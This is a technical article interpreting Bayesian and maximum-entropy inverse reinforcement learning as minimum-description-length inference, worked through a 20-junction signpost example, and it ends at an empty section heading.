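# Bayesian and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as minimum-description-length inference

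## Rewards, behaviour and code lengths

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, given a model of the environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list several uses of IRL, including learning helicopter manoeuvres from an expert pilot, predicting taxi routes, and teaching robots to avoid bumping into people by using recorded walks. They also explain that a reward transfers better to new environments than a copied rule of behaviour does. If the environment changes slightly, the copied rule may be worthless, while the preferences behind it still apply.

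Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in statistics in 1978, the preferred hypothesis or model is the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. The principle can be applied to IRL because the standard IRL methods assign probabilities to behaviour, and every probability distribution defines a code, a scheme for writing outcomes in bits. The total description length for a proposed reward is the number of bits needed to state the reward plus the number needed to describe the agent's behaviour given that reward.

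### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Most IRL methods describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. A policy π is a rule for acting. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, and a stochastic policy gives a probability to each action. The return of π under R is the expected total reward,

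J_R(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ],

where the average runs over the chance moves of the environment and any randomness in the policy. A policy is optimal for R if no other policy has a higher return.

Arora and Doshi define the IRL problem as finding the reward that best explains an agent's behaviour, given an MDP without its reward and either the agent's policy or a set of trajectories (records of the states the agent visited and the actions it took there). In the oldest interpretation, a reward best explains the behaviour if it makes the agent's policy optimal, but far too many rewards satisfy this condition.

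Suppose an agent in a single state can go left or right, and goes left. A reward of 1 for left and 0 for right makes this optimal, as does 5 for left and 2 for right. A reward of 7 for both also does, because every policy has the same return under a constant reward and is therefore optimal. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. The problem is clearest with a reward of zero everywhere. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* therefore begins by characterising the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. In the example, seeing the agent go left a thousand times would not shrink this set.

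Longer decision problems add another kind of ambiguity. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step doesn't change the optimal policies, because the added terms cancel along a route except at its ends. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats the remaining ambiguity as a case of partial identifiability, a statistical term for when data can narrow a quantity down only to a class of values.

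Would it help to assume that the agent is a little noisy? Somewhat. An agent with nothing to gain either way would go left only about half the time, so a thousand lefts in a row do count against the constant reward once the model of the agent is probabilistic. But much of the ambiguity survives. For an agent that maximises reward plus the entropy (roughly, the randomness) of its own choices, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a closed form for every reward that produces a policy π:

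r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)] + ν_t(s).

Here ν is any function of time and state that ends at zero. If ν is zero everywhere, the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability. Any other ν gives a different reward but the same behaviour. A Boltzmann-rational agent's probability of taking an action grows exponentially with the action's value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly concludes that if two rewards have the same Boltzmann-rational policy, no learner that relies on this model can distinguish them.

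Choosing among the remaining rewards therefore requires a criterion other than fit. Bayesians use a prior, and MDL uses description length.

### Probabilities as code lengths

A code assigns a string of bits, called a codeword, to each possible message. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) gives an example with three messages, a, b and c, and the codewords 0, 10 and 11. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split a long string of bits into messages without separators. Codes with this property are called prefix codes. If the codeword for c were 01, the code would lose this property, and the string 010 could mean either a followed by b or c followed by a.

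The lengths L(x) of the codewords in a prefix code satisfy the Kraft inequality,

Σ_x 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1.

In a binary prefix code, no codeword may begin with another, so each codeword takes up a share of all the strings that a sender might transmit. A one-bit codeword takes up half of them, a two-bit codeword takes up a quarter, and so on. These shares don't overlap, so they add up to at most one, which is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, any whole-number lengths that satisfy the inequality are the lengths of some prefix code.

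Now read 2^(−L(x)) as a probability. Short codewords correspond to probable messages, and for any distribution P there is a code with lengths

L(x) = −log₂ P(x),

up to rounding. A message of probability 1/2 takes one bit and a message of probability 1/1024 takes ten. Rounding costs less than one bit on the entire message, and Grünwald ignores it, which is why fractional bits appear in what follows. If the messages really do come from P, no other code is shorter on average. Grünwald is careful to add that using the code commits nobody to this belief. One can code data with P while having no idea what produced them, or while suspecting that no distribution did.

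If the implied probabilities sum to more than one, no decodable code has the claimed lengths. For example, if someone claims a length of one bit for each of three messages, the probabilities sum to 1.5. There are only two one-bit strings, so at least two messages share a codeword and the receiver cannot tell them apart. The same problem arises less obviously when the sender chooses a code after seeing the data. Suppose the data are coin tosses, and the sender has nine codes, one for each probability of heads θ = 0.1, 0.2, up to 0.9. The sender picks the θ that best fits the tosses x and claims the length −log₂ P(x | θ), but the receiver does not know which θ the sender picked. For 20 tosses, the probabilities of all possible sequences, each under its best-fitting θ, sum to about 4.13, so the claimed lengths are too short for any decodable code. A researcher who fits a reward to behaviour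 and then counts only the bits for the behaviour given that reward makes the same mistake.

If the code is fixed in advance, however, a saving is evidence of a pattern in the data. Few strings are short, so few messages can have short descriptions. Grünwald shows that, whichever code is used, at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all binary sequences of a given length can be compressed by more than k bits. A code chosen before a series of fair coin tosses therefore has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of compressing the results by more than ten bits.

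### Two-part, mixture and NML codes

There are several honest ways to use a whole family of distributions P(x | θ) when nobody knows in advance which member will fit.

The two-part code states a hypothesis first and then the data with the hypothesis's help. The total is L(H) + L(D | H), the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data given the hypothesis. If W(θ) is the probability that corresponds to the code for hypotheses, the length is

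L_two-part(x) = min_θ [ −log₂ W(θ) − log₂ P(x | θ) ].

The Bayesian mixture code never names a hypothesis. It averages the family with W as the prior and codes the data with the average:

L_mixture(x) = −log₂ Σ_θ W(θ) P(x | θ).

Normalised maximum likelihood (NML) takes the best-fitting probability that caused the trouble above and divides it by the sum of such probabilities over all possible data. With θ̂(x) for the value that fits x best,

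P_NML(x) = P(x | θ̂(x)) / Σ_y P(y | θ̂(y)).

The table tests the three formulas on 20 tosses, using Grünwald's family of nine coins with equal weight 1/9 on each coin. The figures are new calculations, not Grünwald's.

| | 18 heads of 20 | 10 heads of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Best coin in hindsight (not a code) | 9.38 bits | 20.00 bits |
| Two-part code | 12.55 bits | 23.17 bits |
| Bayesian mixture | 11.88 bits | 21.74 bits |
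| NML | 11.43 bits | 22.05 bits |

The two-part code uses log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, to name the coin. The mixture is never longer than the two-part code with the same W, because a sum is at least as large as its largest term. NML has an overhead of log₂ 4.13, or 2.05 bits, on every sequence, and Grünwald proves that no other code has a smaller worst-case overhead. The mixture is shorter than NML for ten heads and longer for eighteen. For ten heads, all three codes take more than the 20 bits needed to write the tosses out literally, because those tosses show no bias to exploit.

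Other codes are also possible. In *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald (2007) counts four main types, the fourth of which predicts each item from the items before it. He complains about people who equate MDL with just one of the four.

The weak point of the two-part code is L(H), the code length of the hypothesis. The data have a principled code length, −log₂ P(D | H), but the simplest form of the MDL principle gives no comparable rule for hypotheses. The same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, which is partly why Grünwald calls this form "crude". In IRL the hypotheses are rewards, and it is far from obvious how many bits a reward should take.

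### Kolmogorov complexity

The most general measure of description length is the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. Grünwald compares two strings of 10,000 bits. One repeats 0001, and a one-line loop prints it. The other records fair coin tosses, and with overwhelming probability the shortest program for it is little more than a print statement containing the whole string. A program can also output a reward function, so K gives at least a formal meaning to "the number of bits in a reward".

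K depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a number c such that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every x.

This is because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other, and the interpreter's length does not depend on x. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but for short ones it can exceed the difference in complexity between two hypotheses, so changing the language may reverse which one counts as simpler. Also, no program can compute K for every input. Grünwald gives these two reasons for using more restricted codes in practice.

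### Actions, trajectories or policies

The "behaviour" whose description a reward shortens may be single actions, whole trajectories or a whole policy. A code for actions, given the states in which the agent took them, has length Σ_t −log₂ π(a_t | s_t). It needs no bits for the environment's transitions, because the receiver already has the states. A code for whole trajectories must also describe the environment's random transitions. If the model builds a trajectory step by step, these add the same length under every reward, so they don't affect comparisons between rewards. A code for a whole policy must also describe what the agent would do in states it never reached.

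The main IRL methods code actions or trajectories. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramachandran and Amir, combines a prior with evidence from the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over rewards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents maximum-entropy IRL in terms of trajectories. The most random distribution over trajectories that still matches the expert's average features (measured quantities such as speed or distance) has an exponential form, and the reward's weights are fitted by maximum likelihood. Maximum-entropy IRL can also work action by action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes it as fitting stochastic policies that come from "soft" Bellman equations, which smooth out the maximum over actions in the usual recursive equations for the value of a state.

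The learner observes a whole policy mostly in theoretical work. Two of the three algorithms in Ng and Russell's paper assume that the learner has the entire policy, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) models the data source as a function from a reward to a policy, which the learner observes in full. In that setting, a reward either reproduces the policy or fails to. Giving a policy a code length also requires a probability distribution over policies. The natural starting point is a baseline distribution ξ, which gives the probability of each policy before any reward is assumed.

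### Twenty junctions

For example, a traveller passes 20 junctions and turns left or right at each. Both turnings lead to the next junction. Every junction has a signpost that points left or right, and the traveller follows it at 18 of the 20.

As an MDP, this example has 20 states in which the traveller must choose, two actions, no chance moves and no discounting. There are 2^20 deterministic policies. If ξ makes them all equally likely and no reward is assumed, a route takes 20 bits, one for each turn. The signposts add nothing to the code length, because they belong to the environment and both sender and receiver can read them. Because the traveller meets each junction exactly once, a deterministic policy, its trajectory and its list of actions are all the same string of 20 symbols. Describing any of the three therefore takes 20 bits here, though in most real problems the code length would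 depend on which one was described.

A shorter description records only whether the route followed or ignored the signpost at each junction. The route is then equivalent to a run of 20 tosses with 18 heads, so the first column of the table applies and the three codes need between 11.4 and 12.6 bits. Grünwald's 2007 book describes another method, which states how many items of each kind a sequence contains and then gives its position in the list of all sequences with those counts. The number of followed signposts has 21 possible values, so stating it takes log₂ 21 = 4.39 bits. There are 190 routes that ignore exactly two signposts, so the position takes log₂ 190 = 7.57 bits, for a total of 11.96 bits.

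Three candidate rewards might explain the route:

- The signpost reward pays one point for each signpost followed. The traveller's return is 18, and the best possible is 20.
- The constant reward pays the same at every junction whatever the traveller does, so all 2^20 policies are optimal.
- The exact-route reward pays one point for the precise sequence of 20 turns that the traveller took, and nothing for any other sequence. Only the traveller's own policy is optimal among the deterministic ones.

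If the behaviour must be optimal, the constant reward and the exact-route reward both pass. The signpost reward fails at two junctions, although most onlookers would surely give it as the explanation. The exact-route reward fits perfectly, but stating it requires spelling out the route. If all routes are treated as equally likely, that takes 20 bits, the same as encoding the route without a reward.

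The exact-route reward also doesn't strictly fit the definition of an MDP, because it depends on all the turns together rather than on the current junction and action. Letting the state record every turn so far would fix this, but it would replace 20 decision points with 2^20 − 1. It is easier to award the single point at the end of the journey and keep the original 2^20 policies. The return J_R(π) is well defined for each of these policies under either approach.

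## The Boltzmann likelihood as a code for behaviour

Bayesian IRL needs a probability for each action, given a reward. Ramachandran and Amir build this probability from Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

p(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)).

The partition function Z(s) sums the exponential weights of all the actions available in s, so dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. The rationality parameter β controls how strongly value affects choice. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best action. Ramachandran and Amir, who write it as α, interpret it as confidence in the expert's ability to pick good actions. Their main argument for the exponential is that it is easy to work with, but the maximum-entropy principle provides a better one.

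### The length of a single action

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of this probability gives a code length:

L(a | s, R) = [ −βQ(s, a) + ln Z(s) ] / ln 2 bits.

Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms into bits. The first term shortens an action's codeword by β/ln 2 bits for each extra unit of value, or 1.44 bits at β = 1. The second term lengthens the codewords for all actions in the state by the same amount, just enough to satisfy the Kraft inequality.

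The signpost reward pays a point for following the sign at a junction. With β = 1, the traveller follows it with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731, so following the sign takes 0.45 bits and ignoring it takes 1.89 bits. Either turn takes exactly one bit when no reward is assumed. Points available at later junctions don't affect these code lengths, because they raise Q by the same amount for both turns and the changes in −βQ and ln Z cancel. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert's policy doesn't change over time, which lets them multiply the probabilities of separate actions, so the code lengths add. Eighteen followed signs and two ignored ones take 11.92 bits, compared with 20 bits without the reward.

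In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) consider an agent that maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, where λ corresponds to 1/β. For this agent, λ ln Z(s) is the value of being in state s: V(s) = λ ln Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ). The code length of an action, in natural units, is then (V(s) − Q(s, a))/λ, so an action's code is longer the further its Q-value falls below the value of the state. This Q is a "soft" Q, calculated on the assumption that the agent will go on choosing noisily, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's Q is calculated on the assumption that it will choose perfectly from the next step onwards. For some rewards this difference changes the code length by many bits.

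### The saving for a whole policy

The same exponential rule applies to whole policies if the return J_R(π) takes the place of Q and the baseline distribution ξ supplies the starting probabilities:

P(π | R) = ξ(π) exp(βJ_R(π)) / Z(β), with Z(β) = Σ_π ξ(π) exp(βJ_R(π)).

Here Z(β) is the average of exp(βJ_R) over policies drawn from ξ. Coding the policy under ξ alone takes −log₂ ξ(π) bits. Subtracting the length under P(π | R) from this leaves the saving:

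saving = [ βJ_R(π) − ln Z(β) ] / ln 2 bits.

The baseline probability of the observed policy has dropped out, and ξ now matters only through Z.

A route chosen at random follows each sign with probability 1/2, so under the signpost reward each of the 20 junctions contributes a factor of (1 + e^β)/2, and Z(β) = ((1 + e^β)/2)^20. The traveller's return is 18. The figures for the junctions, including those that follow, are new calculations.

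| β | βJ, in bits | log₂ Z(β), in bits | Saving, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.97 | 17.89 | 8.08 |
| ln 9, about 2.2 | 57.06 | 46.44 | 10.62 |
| 5 | 129.84 | 124.46 | 5.38 |

At β = 1 the saving is 20 − 11.92 = 8.08 bits, which agrees with the action-by-action total. The saving is largest at β = ln 9, where the model gives the traveller a 0.9 probability of following each sign. In general, the best β is the one at which a Boltzmann agent's average return equals the observed return, because that average is the slope of ln Z(β). Raising β shortens the code for each followed sign but lengthens the code for each ignored sign by much more. At β = 5 each of the two ignored signs takes 7.2 bits, and above about β = 6.9 the signpost reward makes the description longer than 20 bits. The length becomes infinite in the limit of perfect rationality, as β goes to infinity. This corresponds to the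 older verdict that the signpost reward fails because the traveller was not optimal.

The exact-route reward pays one point for the traveller's precise sequence of turns. Only one policy in 2^20 earns the point, so Z(β) = 1 + (e^β − 1)/2^20. At β = 1 this is almost exactly 1, so the saving is 1.44 bits, the value of the single point. The probability of the traveller's route rises by a factor of e but remains very small. The route becomes likely only when e^β is comparable to the number of alternatives, about a million. At β = 13.9 the route has a probability of about one half and the saving is 19 bits. The saving approaches 20 bits as β grows further, but at β = 13.9 the signpost reward would already be adding 20 bits to the description.

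The action-level and policy-level codes agree when the Q-values are soft, transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting. The soft Q of an action is then its reward plus the value of the next state. Summing (V − Q)/λ along a trajectory cancels each later V and leaves the value of the first state minus the rewards collected, all divided by λ. This is the policy-level code length, with a single partition function for the whole trajectory.

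The agreement can fail with Ramachandran and Amir's Q-values. If the state records every turn so far, the exact-route reward has proper Q-values. While the traveller is still on the route, the correct turn has a Q-value of 1 and the wrong turn a Q-value of 0, because the calculation assumes perfect choices later. The single point of reward therefore counts at all 20 junctions, and at β = 1 the saving is 10.96 bits instead of 1.44. Soft Q-values allow for the fact that a noisy traveller will almost certainly leave the route later, so the correct and wrong turns have almost the same value at the first few junctions. For the signpost reward, both kinds of Q-value give a saving of 8.08 bits.

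### What the partition function charges for

A high return is not enough for a large saving. Suppose a reward pays 18 points to any traveller who follows at least ten signposts, and nothing to the rest. The traveller's return is 18, exactly as under the signpost reward. But 58.8 per cent of all routes follow at least ten signs, and they all earn the same 18 points. At β = 1 they make up practically the whole of Z, so the saving is −log₂ 0.588, or 0.77 bits. Learning that the traveller did well by this standard narrows the possibilities by less than half. The charge log₂ Z(β) is large when many policies under ξ earn high returns, and the saving is what remains of the traveller's return after that charge. (A rival measure, the fraction score, uses the proportion of equally good policies directly.)

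When β is small, an expansion in powers of β shows which features of the reward matter:

βJ − ln Z(β) ≈ β(J − mean of J under ξ) − (β²/2)(variance of J under ξ).

Only return above the baseline average shortens the code, and a wider spread of returns reduces the saving. A random route follows ten signs on average, with a variance of 5, so at β = 1 the approximation gives a saving of 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 nats, or 7.9 bits. The exact saving is 8.08 bits.

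Leaving out Z therefore changes which reward scores best. Ramachandran and Amir include Z when they define the likelihood, but they call the Z in the combined likelihood a normalising constant. In their proof that their sampling algorithm converges quickly under a uniform prior, they drop it and work with βΣQ alone. Z is the same for every action, but it varies with the reward. Without it, the top score goes to the reward that assigns the permitted maximum to every state, because no Q-value can exceed the return from collecting the maximum at every step. Such a reward makes every policy optimal, so it can't explain the observed behaviour. In the junction example, a constant reward of 7 gives a return of 140. With no Z to subtract, it would appear to save 202 bits on a route that takes only 20 bits to begin with.

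*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) keeps the sum over actions in the denominator and drops only the environment's transition probabilities, which are the same for every reward. To compute the sum, the learner needs Q-values for the actions the expert didn't take as well as for those it did. Computing Q-values from a reward may mean solving the whole planning problem, and a sampler may have to do this thousands of times. The paper's method, ValueWalk, instead proposes Q-values first and then computes the reward from the Bellman equation, by subtracting the discounted expected Q-value of the next step from the current Q-value. This takes much less computation, and the code length of the behaviour can be calculated from the Q-values without any planning.

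### Entropification and the shared normaliser

Exponentiation can turn any loss function into a code, not only a negative reward. A loss function measures how bad a prediction was, for example by the number of errors or the squared distance from the truth. If each outcome has probability proportional to exp(−β × loss), its code length is β × loss plus the logarithm of a normaliser. Grünwald calls this construction "entropification". He developed it in his 1998 thesis, *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Reasoning under Uncertainty*, to extend MDL to decisions and predictions made with imperfect models. It is part of the programme in *Viewing All Models as "Probabilistic"* (Grünwald, 1999).

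Entropification is simplest when the normaliser is the same for every hypothesis. Imagine several forecasters who each predict rain or no rain for 20 days. If a forecaster makes m errors, the code length of the weather given those forecasts is

[ βm + 20 ln(1 + e^(−β)) ] / ln 2 bits.

The second term doesn't depend on the forecaster, because whatever the prediction, one of the day's two possible outcomes is an error and the other is not. So for any positive β, the forecaster with the fewest errors also gives the shortest code, and we can identify that forecaster without computing the normaliser. The same is true of squared error on the real line, because changing the prediction shifts the bell curve without changing the area under it.

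The signpost reward is formally a forecaster that predicts the signposted turn at every junction, and the two signs the traveller ignored are its two errors. All 2^20 rewards that give one point for one specified turn at each junction have the same Z, so the return alone ranks them correctly against each other.

Rewards in general don't form such a family. At β = 1, log₂ Z is 8.95 bits for a reward function that gives reward only at the first ten signposts, half its value for the signpost reward, and about two millionths of a bit for the exact-route reward. A reward function can reward a narrow set of policies or nearly all of them, which affects Z even when the observed policy has the same return. IRL is therefore a case of entropification in which the normaliser must be kept in the comparison.

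### The price of β

The table's saving of 10.62 bits is overstated because it depends on setting β to ln 9, and the sender learned that this was the best value only by looking at the route. The coin-tossing example had the same error, with the coin's bias in place of β.

One remedy is to agree on a short list of β values beforehand. If the list is 0, 1, 2 and 4, naming one of them takes 2 bits. The best choice is β = 2, which saves 10.57 bits before subtracting those 2 bits and 8.57 after. NML needs no list. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, applies it to economic models of choice and includes a version for data with known circumstances, like the traveller's turns with their known signposts. The extra length is again the logarithm of a sum, here of the probabilities of all the routes the traveller could have taken, each calculated with the β that fits that route best.

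Suppose β must be at least 0. For a route that follows k signs, with k at least 10, the best β makes the probability of following each sign k/20. (For k = 20 this is the limit as β goes to infinity.) For a route that follows fewer than 10, the best β is 0 and the whole route has probability 2^(−20). The probabilities of all 2^20 routes, each calculated with its own best β, add up to 3.647, so fitting β adds log₂ 3.647 = 1.87 bits to the code length. This reduces the saving from 10.62 to 8.75 bits, and the route takes 11.25 bits in total. If β could also be negative, to cover travellers who avoid the signposted turn, fitting it would add 2.65 bits and the saving would fall to 7.97.

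*Minimum Description Length codes are critical* (2018) notes that the sum in the NML formula is a kind of partition function. The sum is large when a family of models can fit many different data sets well, much as Z(β) is large when one reward gives high returns to many policies.

Fixing β in advance avoids the extra bits that NML adds for leaving it free. A fixed β = 2 would have saved 10.57 bits over the baseline on this route. But if β were fixed at 5 and the traveller followed only ten signs, the description would take 72 bits instead of the baseline's 20. NML can never exceed the baseline by more than the bits it adds, because β = 0 is always available and reproduces the baseline. With a fixed β, the learner assumes roughly how rational the agent is, and a wrong assumption can change which reward gives the shortest description.

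The number of bits that β adds also depends on the reward. Under the exact-route reward, a large enough β brings the probability of the traveller's own route arbitrarily close to 1, and the best β for every other route is 0. The sum is therefore 1 + (2^20 − 1)/2^20, almost exactly 2, so β adds one bit. That leaves a saving of 19 bits, which is less than the 20 bits needed to spell out the route in the reward. The signpost reward must also be stated, but it gives a net saving if the two sides can pick it from a list of fewer than about 430 equally likely rewards.

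A rule that counts parameters would miss this difference. BIC, a standard rule of this kind, amounts to a penalty of ½ log₂ n bits per parameter, where n is the number of observations. For β and 20 turns this is 2.16 bits under either reward. Cueva gives an example where the difference is much larger. He compares versions of expected utility and Yaari's dual theory, two accounts of choice under risk, that have two free parameters each. Their NML penalties are 1.88 and 5.12 natural units respectively. When he simulated noisy choices from expected utility, BIC identified the right theory in 48 per cent of data sets and MDL in 99 per cent.

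Cueva also has evidence that a noise parameter can shorten a description by more than it adds. He reanalysed an experiment on social preferences in which people played a Prisoner's Dilemma in turns. He coded each theory in two ways, first as a list of permitted choices and then as a random-utility model, the economist's counterpart of the Boltzmann likelihood, which gives each choice a probability. The random-utility versions had slightly higher penalties, but only they compressed the data. Even the best list version produced a description longer than the uncompressed choices. These are small laboratory games, not MDPs, but the comparison is much like the one between noisy and strictly optimal agents in IRL.

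### Which rewards give the same code

Two rewards with the same Boltzmann-rational policy also give the same code. The simplest case is a pair of rewards that differ by a constant. Adding c to the reward at every step changes the returns of all policies equally, as long as they all run for the same number of steps. βJ and ln Z then change by the same amount, so the saving stays the same. If some policies end the journey sooner than others, adding a constant can change the saving, because a positive c favours longer journeys and a negative c favours shorter ones.

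Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step's reward, also leaves the code unchanged. It lowers Q(s, a) by the same amount, Φ(s), for every action in s, so the change in ln Z(s) cancels it. Shaping also changes every policy's expected return by the same amount if the distribution of starting states is fixed and the potential is zero at the end of the trajectory.

Cao and colleagues count the degrees of freedom that the policy leaves in the reward. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries. The policy fixes only n(k − 1) numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The remaining n are free, one for the value of each state. In the junction example, a reward for single turns has 40 entries, and the code depends on only 20 of them.

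Behaviour from a second environment can remove most of this freedom. Cao and colleagues prove that if two entropy-maximising agents share a reward but differ enough in their discount factors or transition probabilities, at most one reward, up to a constant, fits both agents' behaviour. Rewards that give identical codes in one environment may give different codes in another, so a learner who must describe both sets of behaviour with one reward may be able to choose between them.

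Rescaling the reward, by contrast, does change the code when β is fixed, because the likelihood depends only on the product βR. Raising the signpost reward from one point per sign to five at β = 1 gives the same code as keeping it at one point and raising β to 5, and the saving drops from 8.08 to 5.38 bits. If the exact-route reward is worth 20 points instead of one, its saving at β = 1 rises from 1.44 bits to just under 20. The traveller is the same, and both versions of each reward rank the policies in the same order. Comparing rewards at a common β therefore requires a convention about units.

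Fitting β separately for each reward removes the problem. Multiplying a reward by a positive number then only relabels the values of β, and the set of available distributions stays the same. Cueva points out that the NML penalty depends on which distributions are in that set, not on how they are labelled. Rescaling the rewards therefore doesn't change the 8.75 bits for the signpost reward or the 19 bits for the exact-route reward.

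Ramachandran and Amir's proof of fast sampling requires the largest reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states. They say this is not really a restriction because scaling the rewards back up afterwards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but rescaling does change the likelihood. With 20 junctions and at most 1/20 of a point for each sign, the signpost reward saves only 0.57 bits at β = 1. Raising β by a factor of 20 would restore the original code, but the proof requires β to stay fixed as the number of states grows.

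## Maximum entropy as the shortest worst-case code

Ramachandran and Amir chose the exponential likelihood mainly for convenience. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived it from the maximum-entropy principle in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. This likelihood also gives the code with the shortest worst case for someone who knows only the demonstrator's average features.

### From average features to reward weights

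Suppose the reward of a trajectory τ is a weighted sum of its features, θ·f(τ), with unknown weights θ. Two agents with the same average features then receive the same average reward, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng used this fact in 2004 to justify imitating an expert by matching the expert's feature averages. But many different behaviours have the same averages. For example, if the traveller makes the 20-junction journey many times and follows 18 signs on average, they might take the same route every time, choose at random among the 190 routes that ignore exactly two signs, or follow every sign on nine journeys out of ten and none on the tenth.

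From all the distributions with the right averages, Ziebart and colleagues take the one with the highest entropy,

H(P) = −Σ_τ P(τ) ln P(τ),

which is the average length, in natural units, of the best code for P. Any other choice would favour some trajectories for reasons that the features don't supply. If the environment has no chance moves, the solution takes three lines. Write f̄ for the demonstrator's average features, and attach a Lagrange multiplier (a price for violating a constraint) to each requirement:

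H(P) + θ·( Σ_τ P(τ) f(τ) − f̄ ) + μ( Σ_τ P(τ) − 1 ).

Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives −ln P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + μ = 0, and therefore

P*(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ_τ exp(θ·f(τ)).

This is the Boltzmann likelihood for trajectories, with β absorbed into the weights. Here θ acts as the reward weights, but the derivation introduced it as the multipliers on the feature constraints, without assuming a reward. Each weight is the rate at which the maximum entropy falls as the average of the corresponding feature rises. If the number of followed signs is the only feature and its average is 18, the weight is ln 9, the same as the best β in the previous section, and the entropy is 9.38 bits. Near this point, raising the average lowers the entropy at a rate of about 3.17 bits per followed sign.

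In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gleave and Toyer consider the name "reward" for θ only "somewhat" justified. They use it because the soft Bellman equations for the resulting policy look like the ordinary ones.

Maximum likelihood gives the same weights, because the likelihood is highest where the model's average features match the demonstrator's, just as the best β matched the average return. The model's averages are hard to compute in a large environment. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) found that the published algorithms only approximate them, and in its experiments an exact algorithm recovered rewards better.

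Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They compared it with an action-by-action model that uses Q-values as Ramachandran and Amir do. The average log-probability of a driver's route was −6.85 under maximum entropy and −7.91 under the action model. If these are natural logarithms, maximum entropy shortens the description of each trip by about 1.5 bits. Some of that gain may be an artefact, because they saved computing time by spreading their model's probability over a smaller class of reasonably good paths, and a code that covers fewer paths is shorter anyway.

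### The worst-case theorem

The code length of a trajectory under P* is ln Z(θ) − θ·f(τ), so it depends on the trajectory only through its features. Now let the trajectories come from any source P whose average features are f̄. The expected code length is

E_P[ −ln P*(τ) ] = ln Z(θ) − θ·f̄ = H(P*),

which is the same for every such source. The three travellers described above behave very differently, but the code for P* takes 9.38 bits per journey on average for each of them. For the traveller who occasionally ignores every sign, nine journeys in ten take 3.04 bits each and the tenth takes 66.44.

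P* is itself one of the sources with the right averages, and no code has an expected length below H(P*) for that source. Every code's worst-case expected length is therefore at least H(P*), and only the code for P* achieves this bound.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004) give this proof in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*. They present it as a game in which one player chooses a code and an opponent then chooses the source. They trace the result to Topsøe in 1979 and extend it from code length to other loss functions.

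A related result concerns the average code length over data sets instead of the worst case over sources. Feder (1986), in *Maximum entropy as a special case of the minimum description length criterion*, showed that maximising entropy under constraints is the same as minimising the code length needed for all the independent samples whose frequencies satisfy those constraints. Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues (2025) start from the same idea in *Minimax entropy*. They average a model's code length over every data set that could have produced the measured features, and find that for large data sets the maximum-entropy model has the shortest average. This is because almost all large data sets with the measured feature averages have frequencies close to those of P*.

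The code length per journey depends on how many journeys the record contains. If it contains one journey that follows 18 signs, a code for only the 190 routes that fit takes 7.57 bits, as before. If it contains ten journeys that follow 180 signs in total, a code for only the records that fit takes 9.04 bits per journey. For 100 journeys that follow 1,800 signs in total, it takes 9.33 bits per journey. As the number of journeys grows, the length per journey approaches the entropy of 9.38 bits.

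The worst-case guarantee depends on knowing the averages. If a traveller follows 16 signs on average, the code built for 18 takes 15.72 bits per journey, while the code built for 16 takes 14.44. A sender who knows only that the average is at least 17 can use the code for exactly 17, and the expected length will be at most 12.20 bits. Ziebart and colleagues mention a general version of this precaution, in which allowing for bounded error in the feature averages amounts to penalizing the absolute size of the weights.

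A code with the best worst case can also be poor for the actual source. If someone takes the same route every day, each journey needs almost no bits once the receiver has learned the route, but P* still uses 9.38. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should adopt the maximum-entropy principle, and they warn that it can conflict with Bayesian updating. The theorem supports the exponential form as a cautious way to describe behaviour, but it is not evidence that people choose their routes by this formula.

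### Random transitions and the baseline

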